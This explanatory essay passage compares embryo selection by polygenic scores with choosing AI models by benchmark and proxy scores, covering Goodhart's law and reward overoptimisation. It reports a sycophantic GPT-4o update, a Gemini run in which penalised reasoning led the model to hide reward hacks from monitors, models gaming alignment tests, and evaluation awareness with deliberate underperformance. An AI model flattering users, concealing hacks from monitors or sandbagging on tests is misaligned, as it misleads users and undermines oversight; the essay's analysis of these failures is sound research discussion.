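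Rare variants with large effects, which these scores leave out, explain part of this. Souaiaia and colleagues treated being in the top 1 percent for variation in red blood cell size as a hypothetical disease. People in the top 5 percent of scores should have had 4.1 times the odds of this disease, but they had only 1.8 times the odds. The team chose this trait as a clear illustration, so the shortfall is probably smaller for most others, and they did not study actual diseases. Adding known rare variants to the scores raised R² by only 12 percent of its value on average, but raised the odds ratios in the tails by 72 percent. A small change in R² can therefore accompany a large change in how well a score predicts extreme cases.

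Kumar and colleagues found an example in one family with a BRCA1 gene variant that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. Of the family's 14 embryos with below-median polygenic scores for breast cancer, nine carried the variant. Parents who relied on the polygenic score alone could easily have chosen one of these nine. Clinics already offer direct tests that identify embryos with such variants.

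Training runs can also fail for reasons unrelated to ordinary variation. In the Greek study, the run that often left out the requested answer line looks more like a separate fault than the far end of a normal distribution. If half of the failures in the worked example came from a cause the proxy cannot detect, choosing the best of five would lower the failure rate from 1 percent to only 0.64 percent, instead of 0.30 percent.

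Developers will find it hard to check whether their proxy works in the tail. Biobanks contain thousands of people with extreme traits, but a developer whose runs fail 1 percent of the time would need about 2,000 runs to see 20 failures. With fewer runs, the developer can measure the correlation among ordinary runs but has to assume that it holds for the failures. A direct test for a known fault, like the BRCA1 test, doesn't require this assumption.

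### Faults that every candidate shares

Selection also fails if all candidates have the same fault. When both parents in Wang and colleagues' study scored in the top fifth for breast cancer risk, 71 percent of their embryos did too. Choosing the lowest-scoring embryo still helps such a couple, but they may have no low-risk embryo to choose.

The worked example assumed that the five training runs were independent. If they shared half of the variance in their proxy scores, as siblings do in their polygenic scores, choosing the best would lower the failure rate to 0.46 percent instead of 0.30. If they shared nine-tenths of it, the rate would be 0.73 percent. If the recipe alone determined whether a run had the fault, choosing among the runs would not lower the rate.

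*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides evidence that some serious faults depend on the training recipe. It compared misalignment, meaning harmful or unintended behaviour, in models that had learned to exploit flaws in their grading under different training conditions. Each condition had only four or five runs. Two of the comparisons gave a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs, which means that every run in one condition was more misaligned than every run in the other. Without a measure of whether models disrupted monitoring, the p-values rose to 0.016 and 0.024, so the conditions were no longer completely separated.

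A developer using the worse of two such recipes would gain more from changing the recipe than from choosing the best of its runs. The earlier study of 150 safety-trained models supports this, since the data recipe accounted for about half of the variance in how often they refused harmful requests. If the pool includes runs from several recipes, the developer may be able to avoid a fault that one recipe always produces, provided the proxy can detect it.

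## Composite scores and side effects on unmeasured traits

Parents who choose an embryo for one trait usually care about others too, and a developer may want a model that writes good code, reasons well and tells users the truth. Both can combine several scores into one ranking. Selecting on the combined score improves each trait less than selecting on that trait alone would, and it may also change traits that none of the scores measure.

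### The gain per trait

Karavani and colleagues worked out how much each trait loses. Suppose a couple has polygenic scores for T traits, rescales each to a standard deviation of 1, adds them up and picks the embryo with the highest total. If every pair of scores has correlation c, the total has a variance of T + T(T − 1)c, and its covariance with each score is 1 + (T − 1)c. Dividing this covariance by the standard deviation of the total gives the correlation between one score and the total:

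(1 + (T − 1)c) / √(T + T(T − 1)c) = √((1 + (T − 1)c) / T)

The gain in each trait is this number times the gain from selecting on that trait alone. For four traits with uncorrelated scores, the number is √(1/4) = 0.5. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, it rises to √(2.5/4) = 0.79. Selecting the best of five embryos for height alone would add about 2.4 cm, so making height one of four equally weighted traits would reduce the gain to about 1.2 cm if the scores are uncorrelated, or 1.9 cm if their correlations are 0.5. If the four scores are as negatively correlated as possible (c = −1/3), the gain in every trait is zero.

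A couple who values the four traits equally should combine the scores, because four half-sized gains add up to twice the gain from selecting on one trait alone.

With unequal weights, a trait can get worse even when the chooser is trying to improve it. Suppose a couple gives trait A three times the weight of trait B, and the two scores have a correlation of −0.5. By the general version of the formula, A improves by 94 percent of the gain from selecting on A alone, while B worsens by 19 percent of the gain from selecting on B alone.

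The formula also applies to benchmark averages, although this use is new. Kearns's 19 reasoning tasks had an average correlation of 0.48 after adjustment for model size. Choosing a model by its average over all 19 would give 71 percent of the gain on each task that would come from selecting on that task alone. If the tasks were uncorrelated, as they might nearly be among repeated runs of one recipe, the figure would be 23 percent.

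Averaging is more useful when the developer cares about one ability that all the tests partly measure. Suppose four tests correlate at 0.5 with each other only because each reflects the same ability. Each test then correlates at 0.71 with the ability, and the average of the four correlates at 0.89. Selecting on the average therefore improves the ability 26 percent more than selecting on a single test, though it raises the score on that test less.

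### Weighting traits by value and predictability

In 1936, Smith proposed a better method than the plain average for breeding plants, and Lanoy Hazel developed it for animals. According to Iowa State University's *Lanoy N. Hazel*, he solved the practical problem of selecting for several traits at once in his 1941 doctoral thesis, and showed how to estimate the genetic correlations that the method requires.

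The breeder first writes down what an ideal candidate is worth:

H = v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + … + vₙgₙ

Here gₖ is the candidate's true genetic value for trait k, and vₖ is the economic value of one extra unit of it. Since nobody can observe H, the breeder ranks candidates by a selection index, a weighted sum of the available scores. *Selection index theory for populations under directional and stabilizing selection* defines the index as the one that correlates most highly with the unknown H. The weights that achieve this are

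b = P⁻¹Gv

where P holds the variances and covariances of the scores, G holds their covariances with the true traits, and v is the list of values. *Improvement of non-key traits in radiata pine breeding programme* applies this formula to six traits of a timber tree. If the traits are unrelated and each score is a true value plus luck, the weight for each trait is its value multiplied by the score's reliability.

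In an invented example, a developer has eight training runs and values coding and writing equally. True coding ability and true writing ability are uncorrelated across the runs, and each has a standard deviation of 1 point. The coding test has a reliability of 0.9, but the short writing test has a reliability of only 0.2. The table shows the expected gains from three ways of ranking the runs.

| Ranking | Gain in coding (points) | Gain in writing (points) | Total |
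|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the two tests | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Coding test alone | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Selection index (weights 0.9 and 0.2) | 1.22 | 0.27 | 1.49 |

The plain average does worse than ignoring the writing test because luck makes the writing scores vary more, which gives them more influence over the ranking. Dropping noisy subtasks, as Heineman and colleagues did, is a crude version of the index that allows only weights of 0 and 1. The index does better because even a noisy test contains some information.

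To use the index, a developer must estimate G, the relation between each benchmark and what users need, which requires some measurement of the target. Patel and colleagues avoided part of this problem by fitting their 80 weights to models whose ranking on other benchmarks they already knew. The developer must also choose v. A timber breeder can start from market prices, though the long-term value of a trait is uncertain. Honesty has no market price, so a developer has to decide how many points of coding ability a point of honesty is worth. Using a plain average still involves this decision, because it values a point on every benchmark equally.

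### Benchmark weights as incentives

Unlike animals in a breeding program, AI companies can respond to the index, because they see which benchmarks count and work on those. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weights for this situation from a principal–agent model, which economists use to study how one party should reward another's work.

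In the model, a designer publishes a weighted sum of benchmark items, and a laboratory decides how much effort to put into activities such as pretraining and fine-tuning. The laboratory wants a high score but dislikes risk. The designer wants to maximise the social value of the resulting improvements, minus the cost of the effort and a charge for the risk that the laboratory bears. For a single item, the best weight is

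weight = w × x / (x + r × s)

Here w is the item's value to society, x measures how easily the laboratory can improve it, s is the variance of the noise in its score, and r is the laboratory's risk aversion. With many items, the formula becomes v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where the matrix M describes how effort improves the items jointly and Σ describes their noise.

In a selection index, noise lowers the weight because it leads the breeder to pick the wrong candidate. The fraction in this model looks like a reliability, but here noise lowers the weight because it makes the reward for effort uncertain, so a cautious laboratory invests less. The formula is therefore useful for designing a public benchmark, but not for ranking a developer's existing runs.

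To estimate the noise, Haupt and colleagues used eight of the repeated 410-million-parameter runs from PolyPythias, with ten checkpoints from each. They measured how much the result on each question varied between seeds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column adjusts for difficulty, which also affects this variation.

| Benchmark | Median accuracy per question (%) | Median standard deviation between seeds | Adjusted for difficulty |
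|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 51 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| PIQA | 59 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 31 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| MathQA | 24 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| MMLU | 16 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 15 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

HellaSwag is about three times as noisy as MMLU even after the adjustment. Haupt and colleagues suggest this is because HellaSwag uses wrong answers chosen to look plausible to weak models. The model then gives the right and wrong answers nearly equal probability, and a small change from the seed can reverse its choice.

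This result can be consistent with the standard deviation of only 0.12 points that Madaan and colleagues found between seeds on HellaSwag as a whole, because the test averages about 10,000 questions. If the noise were independent across questions, a standard deviation of 0.26 per question would shrink to about 0.26 percentage points for the average. The many-item formula accounts for this, since noise in single items matters little when the same effort improves many of them. The table is therefore no reason to give HellaSwag as a whole a low weight. MMLU's low noise is not a sign of quality here either, because the small models got most of its questions wrong regardless of seed.

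Haupt and colleagues recommend replacing the plain average with weights that reflect all three quantities, but they don't publish a final set of weights. They measured social value with a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to automate or help with. By that standard, every mathematics question they examined ranked below at least one general-knowledge question. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve half of the items, and pretraining was the cheapest for only 14 percent, so a plain average may push laboratories towards fine-tuning.

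The values are the weakest part of the estimate. The researchers used a language model to match benchmark questions to work activities. When they switched to another model, the new ranking of questions correlated with the old one at only 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for assistance. Workers' wishes also leave out students, consumers and safety. The noise and cost estimates come from models with at most four billion parameters, and Haupt and colleagues say they cannot tell how larger models would change them.

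### Correlated response

Giving a trait no weight does not keep it from changing. If candidates' scores correlate with some other trait, choosing the top scorer shifts that trait as well. Breeders call this a correlated response, and its size follows from the gain formula with the other trait in place of the target:

side effect = e(n) × correlation between score and other trait × standard deviation of that trait

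The formula holds whether or not anyone measures the other trait. In genetics, one cause of these side effects is pleiotropy, in which a single variant affects several traits.

Karavani and colleagues cite animal breeding studies in which selection for production and growth caused serious health problems as a side effect in dairy cattle and broilers (chickens raised for meat). Small side effects accumulate because breeders select in every generation, whereas a couple selects only once, which limits the shift in any one child.

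For human traits, the evidence comes mostly from genetic correlations, which measure the extent to which the same variants influence two traits. Higher IQ is associated with a lower genetic risk of most psychiatric disorders, but The Infinitesimal lists positive genetic correlations with autism (0.21) and anorexia (0.06). Educational attainment has larger correlations, 0.30 with autism and 0.28 with bipolar disorder.

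A modest correlation can have a large effect if genes influence the unwanted trait more strongly than the wanted one. Gusev simulated couples who choose among ten embryos with the best possible common-variant score for education. Common variants account for about 4 percent of the variance in education within families and 20 percent of the variance in liability to bipolar disorder. Measured in each trait's own standard deviations, the unwanted shift relative to the gain is

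0.28 × √(0.20 / 0.04) ≈ 0.63

So education rises by about 0.22 standard deviations and liability to bipolar disorder by about 0.14. Gusev found that selection raised the risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4. For a disorder that affects 1 percent of people, the liability-threshold model gives the same increase, to about 1.4 percent.

These figures may be too high, because some genetic correlations reflect family background rather than the effects of a child's own genes. Gusev points out that genetic correlations between education and traits such as body mass index and smoking shrank towards zero when Howe and colleagues compared siblings. If the same is true of bipolar disorder, selecting among one couple's embryos would raise the risk by less.

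In 2026 Herasight reported no substantial adverse side effects for its cognitive score. The company compared the scores of more than 5,600 American children of European ancestry, aged nine and ten, with 20 measures of psychology and behaviour. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and fewer psychotic-like symptoms. They also had slightly fewer autistic traits, by 0.039 standard deviations per standard deviation of the score. That result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but in a sample of this size it is evidence against a positive association with autistic traits.

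The comparison was between unrelated children, so better-off families could have both higher scores and healthier children, which would hide a harmful effect of the genes. Nine-year-olds are also too young for most cases of anorexia or bipolar disorder to have appeared. Herasight did compare siblings for 19 diseases in the UK Biobank and found mostly protective or uncertain effects, but many estimates were imprecise. The results make a large side effect on common childhood problems unlikely. They provide much weaker evidence about rare disorders that begin later, and none about traits the company did not examine.

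### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

The new version generally did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the results suggested that people liked it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before release to judge how it behaves, said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy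 for some time, but its release checks did not test for it.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well because of the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. It began restoring an earlier version on Monday and finished about a day later.

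*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidates with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and its users were more likely to return each day.

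The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss that problem. Either way, the testers noticed something that the larger and more precise measurements did not show. Their impressions were probably less reliable than an A/B test, but more directly related to the trait that was going wrong.

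The A/B test measured approval and return visits. People tend to approve of flattery, so selecting for approval also selects for flattery, just as selecting for education may select for bipolar disorder.

### Separating training from selection

Selection was only part of the cause. For the update, OpenAI also added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

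The two causes can be separated by measuring flattery in the previous version and in every candidate:

total rise = (candidates' average − previous version) + (chosen candidate − candidates' average)

The first bracket is the effect of training and the second is the effect of selection. Take invented numbers in which the previous version flatters users in 10 percent of its answers and five new candidates average 16 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If flattery and user approval have a correlation of 0.5, choosing the candidate that users like best adds

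1.163 × 0.5 × 2 ≈ 1.2 points

Training then accounts for 6 of the 7.2 points. If the candidates' recipes differed enough to give a standard deviation of 6 points, selection would add 3.5 points, more than a third of the total.

OpenAI has not published flattery rates for the candidates it rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate the real shares due to training and selection. The available evidence suggests that training mattered more. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated HH found that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Selection still mattered, because it put HH ahead of the other finalists. It relied on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded, so the A/B test was a poor check on a fault that this reward had probably encouraged.

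A test for sycophancy would have let OpenAI correct for the selection effect. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI added such tests to its release process after the rollback. A developer can use the test to subtract the part of users' approval that flattery predicts, then rank the candidates by the rest. If the test is accurate, this keeps the expected level of flattery at the candidates' average. When approval and flattery have a correlation of 0.5, it reduces the gain in approval by only 13 percent, since √(1 − 0.5²) is 0.87.

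But the candidates' average may itself be too high. The remedy then is to change the training or keep an older model, though the older model may have the same fault. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

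## Selecting on a metric compared with training on it

Scoring an embryo doesn't change its DNA, so ranking embryos doesn't change the relation between score and trait. A developer can rank finished models in the same way, but can also use the score during training to reward or penalise what the model does. Training then favours any change that raises the score, whether or not it improves the target. With GPT-4o, OpenAI used approval from users both to help train the candidate models and to help choose between them.

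### One test, used in two ways

A thought experiment that AI safety researchers have debated shows how much this difference can matter. A developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intend, but only one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail.

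Suppose the developer repeatedly picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it, throwing away each model that fails, until one passes. Out of 100 such models, 10 would be aligned, and 9 of those would pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 would also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, and the developer needs between five and six attempts on average to get a model that passes.

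Now suppose the developer instead penalizes models during training for failing the test. The thought experiment assumes that the test is easy to game, so a small change in parameters is enough to make a failing misaligned model pass without making it aligned. Training is likely to find that change. Nearly every model then passes, but still only one in ten is aligned.

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence, gives the first result:

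odds after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 0.9/0.1 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, or 50 percent. A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If training teaches every model to pass, the ratio falls to 1 and the probability after a pass stays at 10 percent. The 50 percent follows from the assumptions, but this 10 percent rests on a guess about what training would do.

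### When resampling helps little

One objection is that aligned models may be rarer and tests worse than the example assumes. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are twice as likely as misaligned models to pass, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. In the terms used for polygenic scores, the test in the original example explains 39 percent of the variance in whether a model is aligned. If 1 percent of models are aligned, and 90 percent of aligned models and 45 percent of misaligned models pass, the test explains only 0.8 percent. Both variance figures are new calculations, as are the other invented examples below.

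The ideas may also succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90 percent chance that it is hard and none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10 percent, and if the third passes after two failures, it is about 1 percent. The chance falls because each failure is evidence against every idea on the list, including those not yet tried. A developer who keeps going until something passes will end up with an aligned model only 10 percent of the time, the same as without any test.

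Real ideas probably fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme. The same limit applied to faults that every run of a recipe shares.

### When training on the test is better

Other researchers reply that training on a proxy can increase the share of models that are aligned, and that this gain can outweigh the damage to the test. The table gives some possible outcomes.

| Use of the test in training | Aligned before testing (%) | Likelihood ratio | Aligned after a pass (%) |
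|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 50 |
| Models only learn to pass | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Some models become aligned, test becomes useless | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Some models become aligned, test still partly works | 30 | 3 | 56 |
| Most models become aligned, test becomes useless | 60 | 1 | 60 |

Whether to train on the test therefore depends on the two middle columns, which are both hard to measure, and on cost. A developer who can afford only one large training run will probably have to use whatever model it produces, so the first of those columns matters more, and raising it from 10 to 30 percent is worth losing the test.

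The timing of training on a metric may also matter. Early in training, a weak model may be unable to fake good behaviour, so rewarding that behaviour could instil it, whereas a more capable model might only learn to pretend. This is plausible but speculative. It is safer to use a good test to compare ideas on cheap runs, then use only the ideas that tend to produce passing models in the expensive run.

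### Google's penalised reasoning

In a training run at Google, a proxy got measurably worse when training acted on it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which is earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

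Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

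Anyone who judged the model by its words would have seen a large improvement, although its solutions were getting worse. A monitor that read the reasoning perfectly could have caught 89 percent of hacks at the start but only 64 percent at the end. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since models can also learn to hack because hacking earns reward. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If the developers had used the reasoning only to compare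 finished runs, they would have had no reason to expect the model to stop mentioning its hacks.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It covers several effects, and the mildest, which also occurs in embryo selection, is the winner's curse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call it regressional Goodhart in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If true values and noise are independent and normal, the winner's score overestimates its true value on average, but a higher score still always predicts a higher true value, so choosing from a larger pool never lowers the winner's expected true value.

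That reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of strong selection depends on the tail of the difference between proxy and goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which increasing the proxy further does not help the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal.

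An invented example shows how heavy-tailed error can cancel the gain from selection. True quality and ordinary error both have a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. One candidate in 1,000, regardless of quality, also exploits a fault in the marking that adds an enormous and widely varying number of points. If a pool of n candidates contains any that exploit the fault, one of them gets the top score, and its expected quality is average. The usual gain is therefore multiplied by 0.999ⁿ, the chance that no candidate in the pool exploits the fault.

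| Candidates (n) | Gain with ordinary errors | Gain with the marking fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The candidates in this example were fixed before anyone scored them, so selection alone can produce a bad result if the search is large enough. With five candidates, the fault does almost no harm. A developer choosing among a few runs has the same protection as parents choosing among a few embryos, as long as training has not already made the fault common.

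Errors that depend on quality can do harm without heavy tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. Suppose the weaker answers from a model tend to be the more flattering ones, and the judge overrates flattery. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of true quality and a correlation of −0.7 with it, the correlation between score and quality is

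(1 − 1.4) / √(1 + 4 − 2.8) ≈ −0.27

Picking the highest-scoring of ten would then lower expected quality by 0.4 standard deviations, much as choosing by perplexity did for the models that Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned.

The same paper describes a benign form, in which the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero among the highest scorers even though expected quality keeps rising with the score. Range restriction also weakens the correlation among top scorers. A score may therefore be good at finding the top 1% of candidates but nearly useless for ranking them within that group.

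### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues measured how these effects build up under selection and under training. They used reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced them with scores from a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold scores. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of answers.

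They used each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, which leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to change the model's parameters step by step. Best-of-n is close to embryo selection, except that the candidates are answers to one prompt.

To compare results, Gao and colleagues measured how far each method moved the model's answers from where they started. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their answers diverge. For best-of-n it is

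KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. With both methods, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

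Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because it would only slow the rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which strong optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were more robust to optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

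Selection can also push a metric too far, but small pools stay well short of the point where results start to get worse. By the formula above, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If that peak came at 1,000 answers, choosing the best of five would give 60 percent of the largest possible gain, and the best of ten would give 74 percent. A developer who chooses from so few answers gives up some improvement but avoids the decline past the peak.

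Best-of-n and reinforcement learning differed less than the thought experiment might suggest. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were more alike. Reinforcement learning at first gained less on the gold score for the same rise in the proxy score, but it later reached a higher peak than best-of-n.

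This is evidence against a simple rule that selection is safe and training is not. The thought experiment assumes a test with a simple trick that is easy to find, whereas these proxies rewarded many real improvements before they failed. The experiments also used models from 2022 and an artificial judge, so they give no evidence about mistakes that human raters make.

A common safeguard during reinforcement learning is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty helped no more than stopping training early, though they thought the result might depend on the training settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such a penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. Some models then receive an arbitrarily high reward while being no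 more useful than the original.

To illustrate their result, suppose the original model has a one in a billion chance of giving a certain answer, and a fault in the proxy gives that answer a reward of a million. A new model that gives this answer once in a thousand attempts raises its average reward by 1,000, but its other 999 answers are no better than before. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.013, less than a tenth of the 0.19 from choosing the better of two answers. Kwa and colleagues also measured real reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, which makes this failure less likely for those models but doesn't rule it out for future sources of reward.

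The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits the results of these algorithms, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

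Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might fail for models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Current models can recognise some tests. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model facing an impossible coding task considers whether hidden tests will check its answer, and Google examined Gemini 4 Argon for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score is less valid, even for a developer who uses the score only for selection.

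### How much a better proxy allows

Newer work connects reward optimisation directly to the formula for picking a top scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer learns about their quality from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and may move the model by a KL divergence of at most K. Whatever method the developer uses, the gain in true quality is then at most

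σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, the limit is σ√(2K). For best-of-n with many answers, K is about ln n − 1, so this is close to the √(2 ln n) shortcut for the highest of n draws. If the other term is smaller, further optimisation is useless because the comparisons contain too little information. Squaring their number, say from 1,000 to a million, raises the limit by only about 40 percent.

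In this theory, the gain levels off but need not fall. The proxy scores each answer at its expected quality given the data, so its predictions are right on average, even for the top-scoring answer. Well-calibrated polygenic scores have the same property. A real reward model can be overconfident about unusual answers, so the gold score of the answers it favors can decline.

Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the best gain achieved with M comparisons followed √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992. A curve in ln M fit almost as well, at 0.990, while √M reached only 0.803. The gain clearly grows very slowly with more data, but the first two fits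 are too close to determine the exact form of the curve for this proxy.

The researchers got similar results with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which gives higher-scoring answers more weight. But they applied the weights to answers the original model had already written, without training a new model, so both methods chose from a fixed pool. The close fit supports treating this kind of selection like choosing among embryos, but it does not show whether a model changed by training would follow the same curve.

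### Repeated rounds of selection

Developers rarely select only once. They train several candidates, keep the best, study why it scored well and use what they learn to design the next batch. After many rounds, the benchmark has shaped the training recipes even though no model was trained on it, so repeated development falls somewhere between selection and training.

Livestock breeders have long experience of a similar process. In genomic selection, they rank young animals by a DNA score, breed from the best and do the same with the offspring. The score loses accuracy along the way, partly because recombination, the reshuffling of parental DNA, gradually separates the markers from the causal variants they stand for. If this happens to a given pair with probability c in each generation, then after t generations the correlation between them has shrunk to

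(1 − c)ᵗ

of its original value, leaving aside other influences. At c = 1 percent, 90 percent of it remains after ten generations, and at 5 percent only 60 percent does. Selection itself also changes how common the variants are and uses up some of the differences between animals. Breeders therefore keep measuring new animals and re-estimating the weights.

Developers face this gradual loss when they select repeatedly, but human parents select only once, using weights from people who had not been selected by the score. In the earlier example, a developer who picks the best of eight runs gains 0.36 points, given a true spread of 0.5 points and a correlation of 0.5. Ten rounds would add 3.6 points if each new batch had the same spread and the benchmark stayed equally informative. If the correlation fell by a fifth after every round, ten rounds would add only 1.6 points. The benchmark scores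 could keep rising at the old rate, so the developer would not notice the loss without measuring the target again.

Training with human feedback has an equivalent of the breeders' remedy, which is to collect new ratings and train a new reward model at intervals. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds cover the same total distance d, each with a new reward model, the final gold score rises by

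β × d × ln k

Four rounds therefore bring twice the benefit of two. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add together, which the researchers did not test. It applies only to the part of the loss that comes from β. New reward models as noisy as the old ones still produce the ordinary regressional loss.

Experience with image benchmarks is more encouraging. Researchers have tuned their methods on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years. When others collected new test images using the original procedures, accuracy fell, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. The new images seem to have been harder for all the models, and the top models had not ranked highly just by luck, despite years of test reuse.

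The size of the test sets helps explain this. For Jordan's fully trained networks, luck on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images produced a standard deviation of 0.145 points in accuracy. The best of 1,000 equally good networks would therefore score only about 0.5 points above its true accuracy (3.241 × 0.145). Adapting each new attempt to earlier results can inflate scores by more than this, but a single accuracy figure gives little information about individual images.

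This reassurance applies only to new questions of the same kind. It is also weaker for language models, which learn from huge amounts of text that may include benchmark questions and their answers. If a developer lets such questions into the training data, the model is being trained on the benchmark, even if the developer planned only to select with it.
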